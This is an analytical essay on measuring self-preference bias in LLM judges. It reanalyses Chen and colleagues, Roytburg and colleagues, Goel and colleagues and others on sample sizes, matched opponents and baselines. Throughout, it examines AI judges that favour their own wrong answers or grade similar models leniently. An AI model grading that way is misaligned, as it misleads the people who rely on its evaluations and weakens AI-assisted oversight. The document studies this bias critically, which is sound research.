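Chen and colleagues don't print the number of questions behind each percentage, but some of the percentages suggest there were very few. For five of the judges, they retested the same pairs of answers with the judge reasoning before its verdict. Qwen2.5-14B's HSPP against Phi-3.5-mini on MATH500 was 83.3% without reasoning and 16.7% with it. The simplest explanation is that these are five and one out of six questions. Without reasoning, the same judge scored 100% against Gemma-2-2B and 16.7% against Llama-3.2-1B. Both opponents are far weaker than the judge, so differences like this are probably mostly noise.

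**Unusual questions.** More data would reduce the noise, but the questions on which a weak model beats a strong one would still be unusual. On a four-option exam, a model that knows nothing gets about a quarter of the answers right by guessing. When a weak model beats a strong judge, it has often guessed, and its explanation may be poor or wrong. The judge then has to choose between its own plausible argument for a wrong option and a bad argument for the right one. When GPT-4o beats the same judge, it more often knows the answer and can explain it. A wrong entry in the answer key would also make the weaker model appear to win.

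Suppose a judge gets 160 exam questions wrong. A weak opponent guesses on all of them and gets 40 right. A strong opponent knows the answer to 80, guesses on the other 80 and gets 20 of those right, for a total of 100. The judge sticks with its own answer in 90% of comparisons with a lucky guess and in 20% of comparisons with a well-explained correct answer.

- Against the weak opponent, it keeps its own answer on 36 of 40 questions, an HSPP of 90%.
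- Against the strong opponent, it keeps its own answer on 18 of the 20 lucky guesses and 16 of the 80 known answers. That is 34 of 100, an HSPP of 34%.

In every case, the judge responds only to how convincing the answers are, not to who wrote them.

Weighting the opponents equally in the average gives these small samples too much influence. In the example above, the equal-weight average is 62%, but the judge kept its own answer in 70 of 140 comparisons (50%).

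For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, we can use the paired percentages with and without reasoning to estimate how many questions each opponent contributed. If each contributed the smallest number that fits both percentages, there were 98 questions in total, 60 of them from GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. On this estimate, these two opponents supplied about 61% of the questions but count for 29% of the average. Weighting by questions would lower the judge's HSPP from 56.9% to about 51%. The correction is probably larger for Qwen2.5-72B. In the rerun by Roytburg and colleagues, its six available MATH500 results average 65% with equal weights, but their overall figure is 54.1%, which suggests that they gave more weight to opponents with more questions.

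Some of the 100% figures may count ties rather than votes for the judge's own answer. This would explain why Qwen2.5-3B's LSPR and HSPP against Llama-3.2-1B conflict on MATH500. The judge voted for itself on only six of the 500 questions, but an HSPP of 72.7% requires at least eight failures out of 11 cases, so the published HSPP probably counts ties as failures too.

If so, Qwen2.5-72B's HSPP of 100% against Phi-3.5-mini consists entirely of ties, because an LSPR of 100% means that none of its self-votes were unearned. The other four pairings where its HSPP is 100% contain fewer than 20 unearned self-votes in total, an upper limit found by multiplying its self-votes against each opponent by the share that LSPR classes as unearned. A judge that calls a tie when its opponent's answer is better has made an error, but it hasn't shown self-preference.

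### Are stronger models more biased when they are wrong?

Chen and colleagues claim that stronger judges more often favour their own wrong answers. On MATH500, this claim rests mainly on the Qwen family. Splitting each judge's average HSPP by opponent shows where the increase comes from.

| Judge | Average HSPP against the five weaker opponents | Average HSPP against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|
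| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.7 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.3 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100.0 | 51.7 |

Against the weaker opponents, HSPP rises steeply from the 7B model upwards, but the larger judges almost never lose those contests. Against the two stronger opponents, it goes up and down, and only the 72B model stands out, based on few questions. Roytburg and colleagues likewise note that, under their own method, a highly capable model may provide too few examples of illegitimate self-preference to measure.

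MMLU has more questions, and GPT-4o alone breaks the pattern there. Against GPT-4o, the two smallest judges, Qwen2.5-3B (58.7%) and Llama-3.2-3B (37.8%), have the highest HSPPs, while the three largest, with 70 or 72 billion parameters, score between 10.9% and 25.0%. If stronger judges were generally more likely to prefer their own wrong answers, we would expect to see that here too.

However, a judge may have a low HSPP against GPT-4o simply because it favors GPT-4o's answers, not because it is good at spotting its own errors. Qwen2.5-72B's HSPP of 20.7% against GPT-4o on MMLU implies that it correctly chose GPT-4o's answer about 79% of the time when its own was wrong, assuming that HSPP includes ties. Its overall judge accuracy was only 60.4%, so its accuracy must have been below 60.4% when its own answer was correct. It seems to have favored GPT-4o's answers whether or not they were right.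 The 11 judges voted for themselves against GPT-4o on only 2.0% to 12.9% of MMLU questions, so the others may have done the same.

The results against Mistral-Small are the best remaining evidence for the claim. On MMLU, HSPP rises from 21.3% to 66.0% between the weakest and strongest Llama judges, and from 48.0% to 70.6% between the smallest and largest Qwen judges. These percentages are based on more questions, at least 47 for Llama-3.3-70B and at least 29 for Qwen2.5-32B, going by the paired figures. HSPP also rises with judge strength against most of the weaker opponents on MMLU, so the trend there isn't just a result of averaging.

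Even so, the judges in these comparisons were wrong about different sets of questions. As a model improves, it stops making easy mistakes, and the ones that remain come from harder questions or entrenched misconceptions. Any judge of similar ability would probably find these harder to spot. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that on factual questions strong judges often prefer their own wrong answer to a correct one from a model they usually beat. It doesn't show that they prefer the answer because they wrote it, or that making a judge stronger would make it less likely to reject a given wrong answer.

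### A fixed panel gives every judge a different gap

When the panel of opponents is fixed, every judge evaluates the same opposing answers, but the capability gap varies from judge to judge. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, is fairly close in capability to a 3B judge but much weaker than a 72B one.

Suppose two judges both have an LSP of 0.9 and an ILSP of 0.5. Judge A answers 50% of questions correctly and Judge B answers 90% correctly. Both face the same two opponents, with accuracies of 40% and 80%, on 500 questions. The models make errors independently of one another.

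| Judge | Opponent's accuracy | Only the judge is right | Only the opponent is right | LSPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50%) | 40% | 150 | 100 | 73% |
| A (50%) | 80% | 50 | 200 | 31% |
| B (90%) | 40% | 270 | 20 | 96% |
| B (90%) | 80% | 90 | 40 | 80% |

Averaged over the panel, LSPR is 52% for Judge A and 88% for Judge B, even though both judges treat their own right and wrong answers the same way. Both have a true harmful rate of 50% in this example, but Judge B's estimate is less precise because it is based on 60 comparisons, compared with 300 for Judge A. For the 20 questions that Judge B loses to the weaker opponent, the usual margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way.

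Matching each judge with opponents near its own level would narrow the capability gap and supply more questions on which the judge's own response is worse. But different judges would no longer evaluate the same opponents' responses, which is the problem the fixed panel was meant to solve.

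## Choosing opponents of comparable scale and accuracy

A matched design pairs each judge with an opponent of about the same size and accuracy on the task, instead of using a common panel of opponents for all judges. The two models then swap roles, so both judge the same pairs of responses. Models A and B below are invented, as are their results.

### Building a matched pair

The procedure has five steps:

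1. Every candidate model answers the same questions, and a program scores the answers against the key.
2. The researchers pair models whose accuracy and size differ by no more than a tolerance that they stated beforehand.
3. They check that the two accuracies also agree within each topic and at each level of difficulty.
4. Both models of a pair judge both responses to every question, in both orders.
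5. For each judge, the researchers report how often it rejected its own correct response, how often it chose its own wrong one, and how many discordant items lie behind each rate.

How wide the tolerance in step 2 can be depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. The share of discordant items that the more accurate model deserves to win is:

1/2 + difference in accuracy ÷ (2 × share of questions that are discordant)

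Suppose two models score 81% and 79% and make their errors independently. Exactly one of them will be right on 32% of the questions, and the better model should win 53% of those. If they score 96% and 94%, exactly one will be right on only 9.5% of the questions, and the better model should win about 60% of those. A two-point tolerance on accuracy accepts both pairs, although only the first is well matched. It would be more informative to base the tolerance on the questions that only one model gets right, for instance by requiring that neither model should win more than 55% of them.

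Step 3 is included because two models can have the same overall accuracy but different strengths. Suppose A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, half of them algebra and half geometry. A scores 90% on algebra and 70% on geometry, and B does the reverse. If their errors are independent within each subject, A is wrong and B is right on 170 questions, 135 of them geometry. B is wrong and A is right on another 170, 135 of them algebra. Each judge's harmful rate would therefore mostly reflect its behaviour in its weaker subject. If A often chose its own wrong answers, we couldn't tell whether it favoured them because they were its own or was too weak at geometry to detect the errors.

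Researchers can sort questions by difficulty, measured by how many models outside the pair answer them correctly. Sorting by the pair's own results wouldn't work, because every question that only one of the two models answers correctly would land in the same middle band.

### Why the match needs both size and accuracy

Size is easy to match when developers publish it, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B both have about seven billion parameters, yet Qwen was much more accurate in Chen and colleagues' results on MATH500. As the judge, Qwen voted for itself on 61.4% of the problems and erred on only 5.4% of the discordant items. Those errors include two-thirds of the items where Mistral alone was right, because Qwen failed to choose Mistral's answer on them. Mistral therefore deserved to win at most about 8% of the discordant items. Llama-3.1-8B, which is slightly larger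 than Qwen2.5-7B, voted for itself on only 20.6% of the problems against Mistral.

Models of very different sizes can also be closer in accuracy than we might expect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-70B, which is ten times its size, answered 51% correctly.

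The size of many commercial models isn't public, and the size of others is ambiguous. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them at a time, so researchers have to judge whether to match it with a 3B model or a 35B one.

Matching on size is still useful when possible, because a small model trained heavily on mathematics might solve as many problems as a large general model but be worse at following another model's unfamiliar solution. Size is a rough proxy for that broader ability. A more direct check would be to have both models grade responses that neither wrote, on questions with an answer key, and to pair them only if they grade about equally well.

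Two models with the same accuracy can still differ in how convincing their wrong answers are. One model's errors may be long derivations with a single mistake near the end, while another's are short guesses that no careful reader would accept. The first model will probably choose its own wrong answers more often, because they are more convincing. Length and layout can have similar effects on questions that both models answer equally well. Researchers can limit the length of responses or ask for a common format, but forcing a model out of its usual format may also change its accuracy, so they would need to measure accuracy again.

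### What equal accuracy changes

If two models answer the same number of questions correctly on the same test, each should win exactly half of the discordant items, whether or not their errors are independent. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore choose itself on half of those items. If it chose itself on 70%, the excess couldn't be explained by its being better at the task. The baseline is the same for weak and strong pairs, which makes it easier to compare judges of different ability.

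A judge that flipped a coin would also choose itself half the time, which is why step 5 asks for both error rates.

Matching a strong judge with a strong opponent also brings in more ordinary questions, because fewer of the opponent's wins are lucky guesses. Suppose a model takes a four-option exam and guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. Guesses make up half of its correct answers if it scores 40%, but only about 8% if it scores 80%.

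Researchers could instead take an unequal pair of models and randomly discard some of the stronger model's wins until each model deserved to win half of the remaining comparisons. This would restore the 50% baseline, but the weaker model's wins would be as few and as unusual as before.

### Exchanging the judges

Even when two models are equally accurate, one model's responses may be more appealing. If both judges rate A's explanations as clearer, A will appear to favour itself and B will appear to underrate its own responses. The exchange in step 4 helps to separate this shared judgement from favouritism by letting us compare A's and B's verdicts on the same responses.

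Suppose A and B have 160 discordant items, A deserves to win 80 of them and B the other 80, and neither judge declares a tie. The table shows how often each judge votes for A's response.

| | A correct, B wrong (80 items) | A wrong, B correct (80 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A votes for A's response | 72 | 40 |
| Judge B votes for A's response | 68 | 28 |

Judge A chose its own wrong answer on 40 of 80 items, or 50%. Judge B also chose A's wrong answer on 28 of those items, although B had not written those answers, so most of A's apparent favouritism came from wrong answers that both judges preferred. The difference is 12 items, or 15 percentage points. In the other direction, B chose its own wrong answer on 12 items and A chose B's wrong answer on 8, a difference of 5 points.

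These differences are less precise than they look. If the two judges disagreed on 20 of the 80 items in the right-hand column, 16 one way and 4 the other, the 15-point difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 points.

The exchange also measures two preferences at once. A may have chosen A's wrong answers too often because it favoured itself, or B may have chosen them too rarely because it favoured B. Adding judges that wrote neither response can help separate the two. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judge models in seven languages, uses six such control judges, from Phi-4-mini to Gemini-2.5-Pro. It measures how much more often a judge prefers its own or a related model's responses than human annotators do, then subtracts the same excess for the control judges. If annotators preferred a model's responses in 50% of comparisons, the model itself in 60% and the controls in 56%,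 the remaining self-preference would be 4 points.

After this subtraction, the benchmark's scores remain positive for most combinations of judge, generator and grading criterion. This is better evidence of favouritism than a comparison with people alone, because the subtraction removes any taste that AI judges generally share. But the control judges vary widely in ability, and a judge can differ from their average because it grades better or worse than they do. Using controls of about the same ability as the judge would make that explanation less likely.

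*The Judge Is Not Impartial* makes a similar comparison with rankings. Every judge ranked the same medical answers, and on average a judge placed its own model's answer 1.22 positions closer to first than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All the judges did this, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. It is therefore hard to explain the result as judges correctly recognizing that their own answers were good.

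How many positions a model can gain depends on where it starts. Claude Opus 5, with a mean rank of 1.89, could rise by only about one position, while the two Qwen models, at 6.52 and 6.99, could rise by more than five. The five models ranked between these extremes had mean ranks from 3.37 to 4.62. Comparing those five with one another would come closest to a matched design, although similar rankings from AI judges don't guarantee similar medical accuracy.

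Exchanging judges and matching overall accuracy still leaves the models unequal on individual items. On the 80 items where A was wrong and B was right, B would probably have been the better grader even if neither model favored its own work. Roytburg and colleagues deal with this by matching individual responses, so that the judge and the comparison model have the same outcome on each question.

### How many questions a matched test needs

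The harmful rate uses only the items where the judge is wrong and its opponent is right. If both models answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, that happens on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of questions, or 80 out of 500. For a harmful rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is then:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 80) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points either way

If both models answer 95% of the 500 questions correctly, only about 24 questions are usable and the margin of error grows to 20 points. A judge that chose its own wrong answers half the time would be hard to distinguish from one that did so a third of the time.

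Both calculations are optimistic, because real models share errors, which leaves fewer questions on which exactly one of them is right. Goel and colleagues start from a measure of this overlap called error consistency. It takes the share of questions on which two models have the same outcome, both right or both wrong, and adjusts it for the share expected by chance given their accuracies:

k = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

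If two models are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. If the observed figure is 84%, then k is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A k of 0 means that the errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and a k of 1 means that the two models always succeed and fail together.

The discordant items are all the questions on which the outcomes differ, so rearranging the formula gives their number directly:

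discordant share = (1 − k) × (1 − expected share)

An error consistency of 0.5 therefore halves the number of discordant items. The table applies this to pairs of equally accurate models. The margins again assume a harmful rate near 50%, where they are widest.

| Accuracy of both models | Error consistency (k) | Discordant items in 500 questions | Items the judge deserves to lose | 95% margin, in points | Questions needed for a margin of 5 points |
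|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 250 | 125 | ±9 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 125 | 63 | ±12 | 3,100 |
| 80% | 0 | 160 | 80 | ±11 | 2,400 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 80 | 40 | ±15 | 4,800 |
| 95% | 0 | 48 | 24 | ±20 | 8,100 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 24 | 12 | ±28 | 16,200 |

For two strong models with overlapping errors, a benchmark the size of MATH500 is much too small. Harder questions help, since models that are right about half the time produce the most discordant items. But harder questions are also harder to judge, and a test of only hard questions would be a poor guide to how a judge behaves on everyday ones.

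Researchers can also combine several matched pairs. Ten pairs with 24 usable items each would give 240 items and a margin of error of about 6 points if the items were independent. They usually wouldn't be, because the same difficult questions would turn up in several pairs. Researchers can calculate the margin more safely by resampling whole questions, keeping all the verdicts on a question together.

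### Similar models as opponents

Overlapping errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. Goel and colleagues took the published answers of 130 models to MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, even after the adjustment for accuracy. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. Matching strong models therefore leaves fewer usable items, because the models make fewer mistakes and share a larger fraction of them.

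The researchers made this comparison with their own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Unlike error consistency, CAPA counts two different wrong answers, such as B and D, as disagreement, and it uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their top choices. Error consistency, the simpler measure, is the right one for planning a sample, since a question that both models get wrong isn't discordant whichever options they chose. CAPA is more useful for judging how alike two models are.

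Judges tend to be generous to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks.

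Much of that correlation could come from accuracy, since an accurate model will resemble an accurate judge. When the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions.

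These are correlations, and the researchers say that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. A judge without an answer key also has to rely on its own judgment, so it will accept mistakes it would have made itself. Either way, the judge is likely to treat a similar opponent's answers with some of the same leniency as its own, which makes the measured self-preference too low.

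Choosing an opponent from another developer reduces this problem and should also produce more discordant items. But as the opponent's answers become less similar to the judge's, votes for the judge's own answers may increasingly reflect agreement with their reasoning, which makes those votes weaker evidence of a preference based on authorship. Because neither kind of opponent suits every purpose, a matched study should report how similar the two models are as well as how accurate.

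### Experiments with comparable models or responses

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) pairs models by version and size, and has each model judge both responses in its pair. It also swaps the order of the responses and limits their length, which removes two differences that matching on size does not. It relies on the verdicts of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) to account for the remaining differences in quality.

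*Beyond the Surface* finds less self-preference in larger models. This is compatible with the claim by Chen and colleagues that stronger judges more often favour their own wrong answers. Their claim concerns only wrong answers, while *Beyond the Surface* compares how a judge evaluates its responses in general with how outside models evaluate them. A larger model could be less biased overall and still tend to favour its few wrong answers.

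Raw self-preference scores vary widely across recent models when opponents aren't matched. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the average scores that ten judges gave to their own work and to other models' work. Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points higher, GPT-5.5 0.86 points higher and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 points higher. Grok 4.3 scored its own work 0.67 points lower, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 0.90 points lower. All five differences were statistically significant, but they don't control for confounds such as quality, and fair judges of unequal ability could produce the same mix of positive and negative differences. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared when confounds were controlled for.

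Two of the ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, scored their own work almost the same as the work of others. This isn't good evidence of fairness, because both put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, which left little room to favour anyone.

Such a judge can appear biased, depending on which responses it grades. In *SALIERI*, a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, Lin (2024) studied this problem in judges that score one response at a time. Earlier work measured bias by comparing a judge's score for its own response with a trusted outside grader's score. Suppose a judge gives every summary 3 out of 5. If the outside grader gives one of the judge's own summaries a 1 and another a 5, the judge appears to overrate the first by two points and underrate the second by two, even though its scores don't depend on who wrote the summary.

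Lin corrects for this by matching each of the judge's own responses with one of similar quality from a baseline model, then comparing the judge's errors in scoring the two. In the example, the judge would also overrate the baseline model's poor summary by two points, so the apparent bias would disappear.

Lin tested the method on SummEval, a set of news summaries with quality ratings. Before matching, the bias scores of high-quality and low-quality responses differed by 2.55 for Llama 2 7B and by 1.44 for the more capable Llama 3 8B. After matching, the differences were 0.75 and 0.69. A perfect method would bring them to zero, so matching removed much of the distortion caused by response quality, but not all of it. The two judges also had nearly equal differences after matching, which supports Lin's suspicion that smaller models appear more biased towards themselves, as an earlier study had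 reported, partly because they are worse at telling good responses from bad ones.

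## Comparing the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers

A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may be judging badly because the question is too hard for it, even when its opponent is equally accurate. Roytburg and colleagues argue that earlier experiments counted such votes as favouritism. They compare the judge to a student who couldn't solve a problem and now faces it as a multiple-choice question. The student may guess or go by superficial features of the options.

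Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answers an average probability of 45%, when a perfect judge would give them zero. Whether this shows self-preference depends on the probability it gives other models' wrong answers to the same questions. If that is also 45%, the judge shows no particular preference for its own. If it is only 20%, the judge's own wrong answers receive 25 points of extra support.

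### The baseline, step by step

Roytburg and colleagues call their control the Evaluator Quality Baseline. It has six steps:

1. Take the questions on which the judge's response is worse than the opponent's.
2. For each question, find other models whose responses are also worse than that opponent's. These are the stand-in responses.
3. Have the judge compare its own response with the opponent's in both orders, and average the two probabilities that it gives to its own.
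4. Repeat the comparison with each stand-in in place of the judge's own response, and average over the stand-ins.
5. Subtract the stand-in average from the judge's probability for its own response.
6. Average these differences over all the questions and run a paired t-test, which checks whether the average is further above zero than chance would easily explain.

We can apply this to the earlier question about the number of days from 3 March to 3 May. The opponent correctly answered 61 and the judge answered 60. Suppose two other models answered 62 and 59, and the judge gave these probabilities to the wrong answers:

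| Response compared with the opponent's 61 | Shown first | Shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own, 60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| First stand-in, 62 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Second stand-in, 59 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The stand-ins average 0.45, so the difference for this question is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Every row has the same question and the same opponent's answer, so a hard question or a poor explanation of the opponent's correct answer should raise all three averages and largely cancel out in the subtraction.

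The t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √number of questions)

Suppose the differences on five questions are 15, 5, −10, 20 and 10 points. The average is 8 points, the standard deviation is about 11.5 and t is about 1.6. A judge with no favouritism would produce a value that high about one time in ten, so the result isn't significant at the usual 5% level. With 50 questions and the same average and spread, t would be about 4.9, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

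The test is one-sided, so it detects only a preference in the judge's own favour. A judge that clearly prefers the stand-ins gets a p-value near 1 and counts as having no significant self-preference.

### What remained after the subtraction

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments, with 16 judges and nine datasets in all. They took mathematics problems, exam questions and coding exercises from Chen and colleagues, and two sets of news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues. *Beyond the Surface* supplied general instructions (AlpacaEval), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and German-to-English translations. Mahbub and Feng's experiment supplied multiple-choice questions about long passages (QuALITY). Other models decided which response was better for the summaries, instructions, misconception questions and translations.

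The table gives seven of the 54 results. The first three numeric columns are in percent or percentage points. The stand-in column is calculated from the two published figures on either side of it.

| Judge and task | Support for its own worse response | Support for stand-ins | Difference | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 | 50 |
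| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5 | 35.2 | +0.3 | 145 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 | 210 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| GPT-4, CNN summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 |

The tiny model Qwen2.5-0.5B is the clearest example of the confound. It had the highest raw rate of the eight judges on AlpacaEval, but it gave about 50% to every worse response, whoever wrote it. It probably couldn't tell the responses apart.

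The correction also changes which judges look most biased. On the coding exercises, Qwen2.5-3B had the highest raw rate, 50.1%, but a difference of −0.4 points. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw rates, 25.8%, but the largest difference, 10.3 points. A developer using the raw rates to choose which judge to fix would have picked Qwen2.5-3B instead of Qwen2.5-72B.

The comparison also helps explain why strong judges had such high harmful rates against weak opponents. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers to correct ones from Llama-3.2-1B 99.6% of the time. But it also preferred the stand-ins about 87% of the time, so most of that apparent favouritism did not depend on who wrote the wrong answer. This fits the idea that a weak model's correct answers are often lucky guesses.

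Even so, a 12.2-point difference remained in that pairing, and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers to the stand-ins against all seven opponents on MMLU. The difference ranged from 9.5 points against Gemma-2-2B to 33.6 against Phi-3.5-mini, so a single unusual opponent is unlikely to explain the result.

Among the Qwen judges on MMLU, the difference also rises steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model through 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1 to 19.3 for the 72B model. Chen and colleagues' claim that stronger judges more often favour their own wrong answers therefore still partly holds after the control. More self-preference remained on MMLU than Roytburg and colleagues expected from a multiple-choice exam, with seven of 11 judges still showing a significant preference. They suggest that post-training may lead models to favour certain styles of persuasion. On MATH500, only two of the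 11 judges still showed a significant preference.

The researchers made the same comparison on questions where the judge's response was better than the opponent's, using stand-ins that were also better. The average difference was −0.06 points, practically zero. A judge that generally prefers its own text should favour it on these questions too, although judges that already give good responses close to 100% have little room to give their own a higher score.

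### Reading the 89.6%

Roytburg and colleagues summarise their results, which they say cover 37,448 comparisons, as an average reduction of 89.6%. To get the reduction for one judge, they take the difference left after the subtraction and express the drop from the raw rate as a percentage of that raw rate. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, the figure falls from 54.1 to 20.0, a reduction of 63%. Since the amount subtracted is the judge's support for the stand-ins, the calculation simplifies:

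relative reduction = support for stand-ins ÷ support for the judge's own response

A reduction of about 90% therefore means a judge supported other models' worse responses about nine-tenths as much as its own. Without the four summary results, the judges' support averaged 38.8% for their own worse responses and 34.0% for the stand-ins, a difference of 4.8 points.

The percentage reduction depends heavily on how often a judge makes mistakes. Qwen2.5-14B on AlpacaEval and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 had nearly the same difference, 9.2 and 9.4 points. But the reduction was 63% for Qwen2.5-14B and 81% for Qwen2.5-7B, because Qwen2.5-7B gave far more support to wrong answers from all models. The difference in points is a better measure of how much a judge favours itself.

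Some reductions also exceed 100%, as Llama-3.2-3B's does on MMLU (167%), because the judge supports the stand-ins more than itself. These values offset the smaller reductions of judges that do favour themselves, so the average reduction on MMLU is 93% even though most judges kept a significant self-preference there. Capping every reduction at 100% lowers the MMLU average to 86% and the overall average to about 85%.

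The published average appears to leave out the four summary results, which show reductions of 136% to 148%. The main table's results average 89.5% without those four, almost exactly the published figure, and 93.5% with them.

The paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and the conference page describes the result in two other ways. In the abstract, Roytburg and colleagues write that 51% of earlier findings keep their statistical significance, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". In the main table, the significant findings account for only about 54% of the summed raw rates, so the table doesn't support reading 89.6% as their share of the self-preference. In a summary for lay readers, they write that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances. That can't be a count of findings, since about half remain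 significant. The table supports reading 89.6% only as the average relative reduction.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* cites the result in yet another form, attributing roughly 90% of measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty. But a judge can also be confidently wrong, as Qwen2.5-72B was when it gave 87% to other models' wrong answers against Llama-3.2-1B. The baseline separates errors that favour the judge from errors that would favour any model, whether or not the judge was confident.

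The paper's text and main table disagree in several places:

- The text counts five MATH500 judges with a difference at or below zero, while the table has seven.
- The text puts the share of all results at or below zero at 44%, while the table has 21 out of 54, or 39%.
- The comparisons listed in the table add up to 23,399, well short of 37,448.
- In the text, Llama-3.1-8B's rate on AlpacaEval drops from 49% to 3.2%. In the table it drops from 39.1% to 6.8%.

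These discrepancies don't change the overall pattern, but the table is the safer source for individual figures. The claim that about half the findings remain significant is correct, since 28 of the 54 results have a p-value below 0.05.

### Small samples

A result that isn't significant may mean that a judge has no self-preference, or that the experiment was too small to detect it. The strongest judges on MATH500 contribute only 20 to 30 comparisons each. Working backwards from the published p-values gives rough 95% intervals:

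| Judge and task | Comparisons | Difference, in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 29 | +9.4 | −2 to +21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MATH500 | 28 | −2.8 | −13 to +8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 20 | +20.0 | +10 to +30 |

Qwen2.5-7B counts as having no significant self-preference because its p-value is 0.051, but its true preference could be as large as Qwen2.5-72B's estimate. Qwen2.5-14B's estimate is negative, but it could still favour its own wrong answers by several points. By contrast, the result for Qwen2.5-0.5B on AlpacaEval comes from 1,476 comparisons and rules out a preference of half a point or more.

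*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) shows how to report a result like this more fully. It tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts when a program has verified that the corrections are good. The gap between models that had written the draft and models that had not was −5.1 points, with a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7. The paper therefore reports no detectable self-preference but adds that effects smaller than about 13 points remain possible.

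Some of the significant results may also be due to chance. With 54 tests at the 5% level, we would expect up to about three false positives even if no judge favoured itself. Nineteen results remain significant under a strict correction, which divides 0.05 by 54 and so requires a p-value below about 0.0009. These include Qwen2.5-72B's results on both MATH500 and MMLU. The intervals in the table are too narrow if the same question appears against several opponents.

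### Are the stand-ins really comparable?

The baseline matches responses by outcome only, so a wrong answer with one subtle slip counts as equivalent to nonsense.

This is most likely to distort the results for strong judges. The models that fail on the same questions as a strong judge will often be weaker than it, and their mistakes may be easier to spot. Suppose a judge gives 60% to any wrong answer with a subtle error and 30% to any with an obvious one. All its own errors are subtle, but 60% of the stand-ins' errors are obvious, so it gives their answers an average of 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%. The baseline will show a self-preference of 18 points, about as large as Qwen2.5-72B's, even though this judge ignores authorship.

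For a weak judge, the distortion can go the other way. A stronger model's mistakes may be better argued than the judge's own, which would push the difference below zero. This may be why Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers on MMLU 12.6 points less than it gave the stand-ins. The same effect could hide a real preference for its own answers.

The news summaries raise the same problem. GPT-4's stand-ins came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, large models released after GPT-4. GPT-5.2, the gold judge, had rated both GPT-4's summary and the stand-in worse than the opponent's, but the stand-in could have lost narrowly and GPT-4's summary by a wide margin. GPT-4 gave the stand-ins 67%, so it usually disagreed with GPT-5.2 about them. The figure of −17.8 is weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries, because it could also reflect better stand-ins or a difference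 between the two judges' preferences.

Roytburg and colleagues recognise that a stand-in could be much better or worse than the judge's own response. Their main reply is that the stand-ins come from models about as strong as the judge. They calculated how often each judge's responses beat the opponents', then did the same for the models that supplied its stand-ins, giving more weight to models that supplied more of them. The two win rates correlate at 0.85 and are close to equal. They explain that a model much stronger than the judge shares few of its failures and so supplies few stand-ins.

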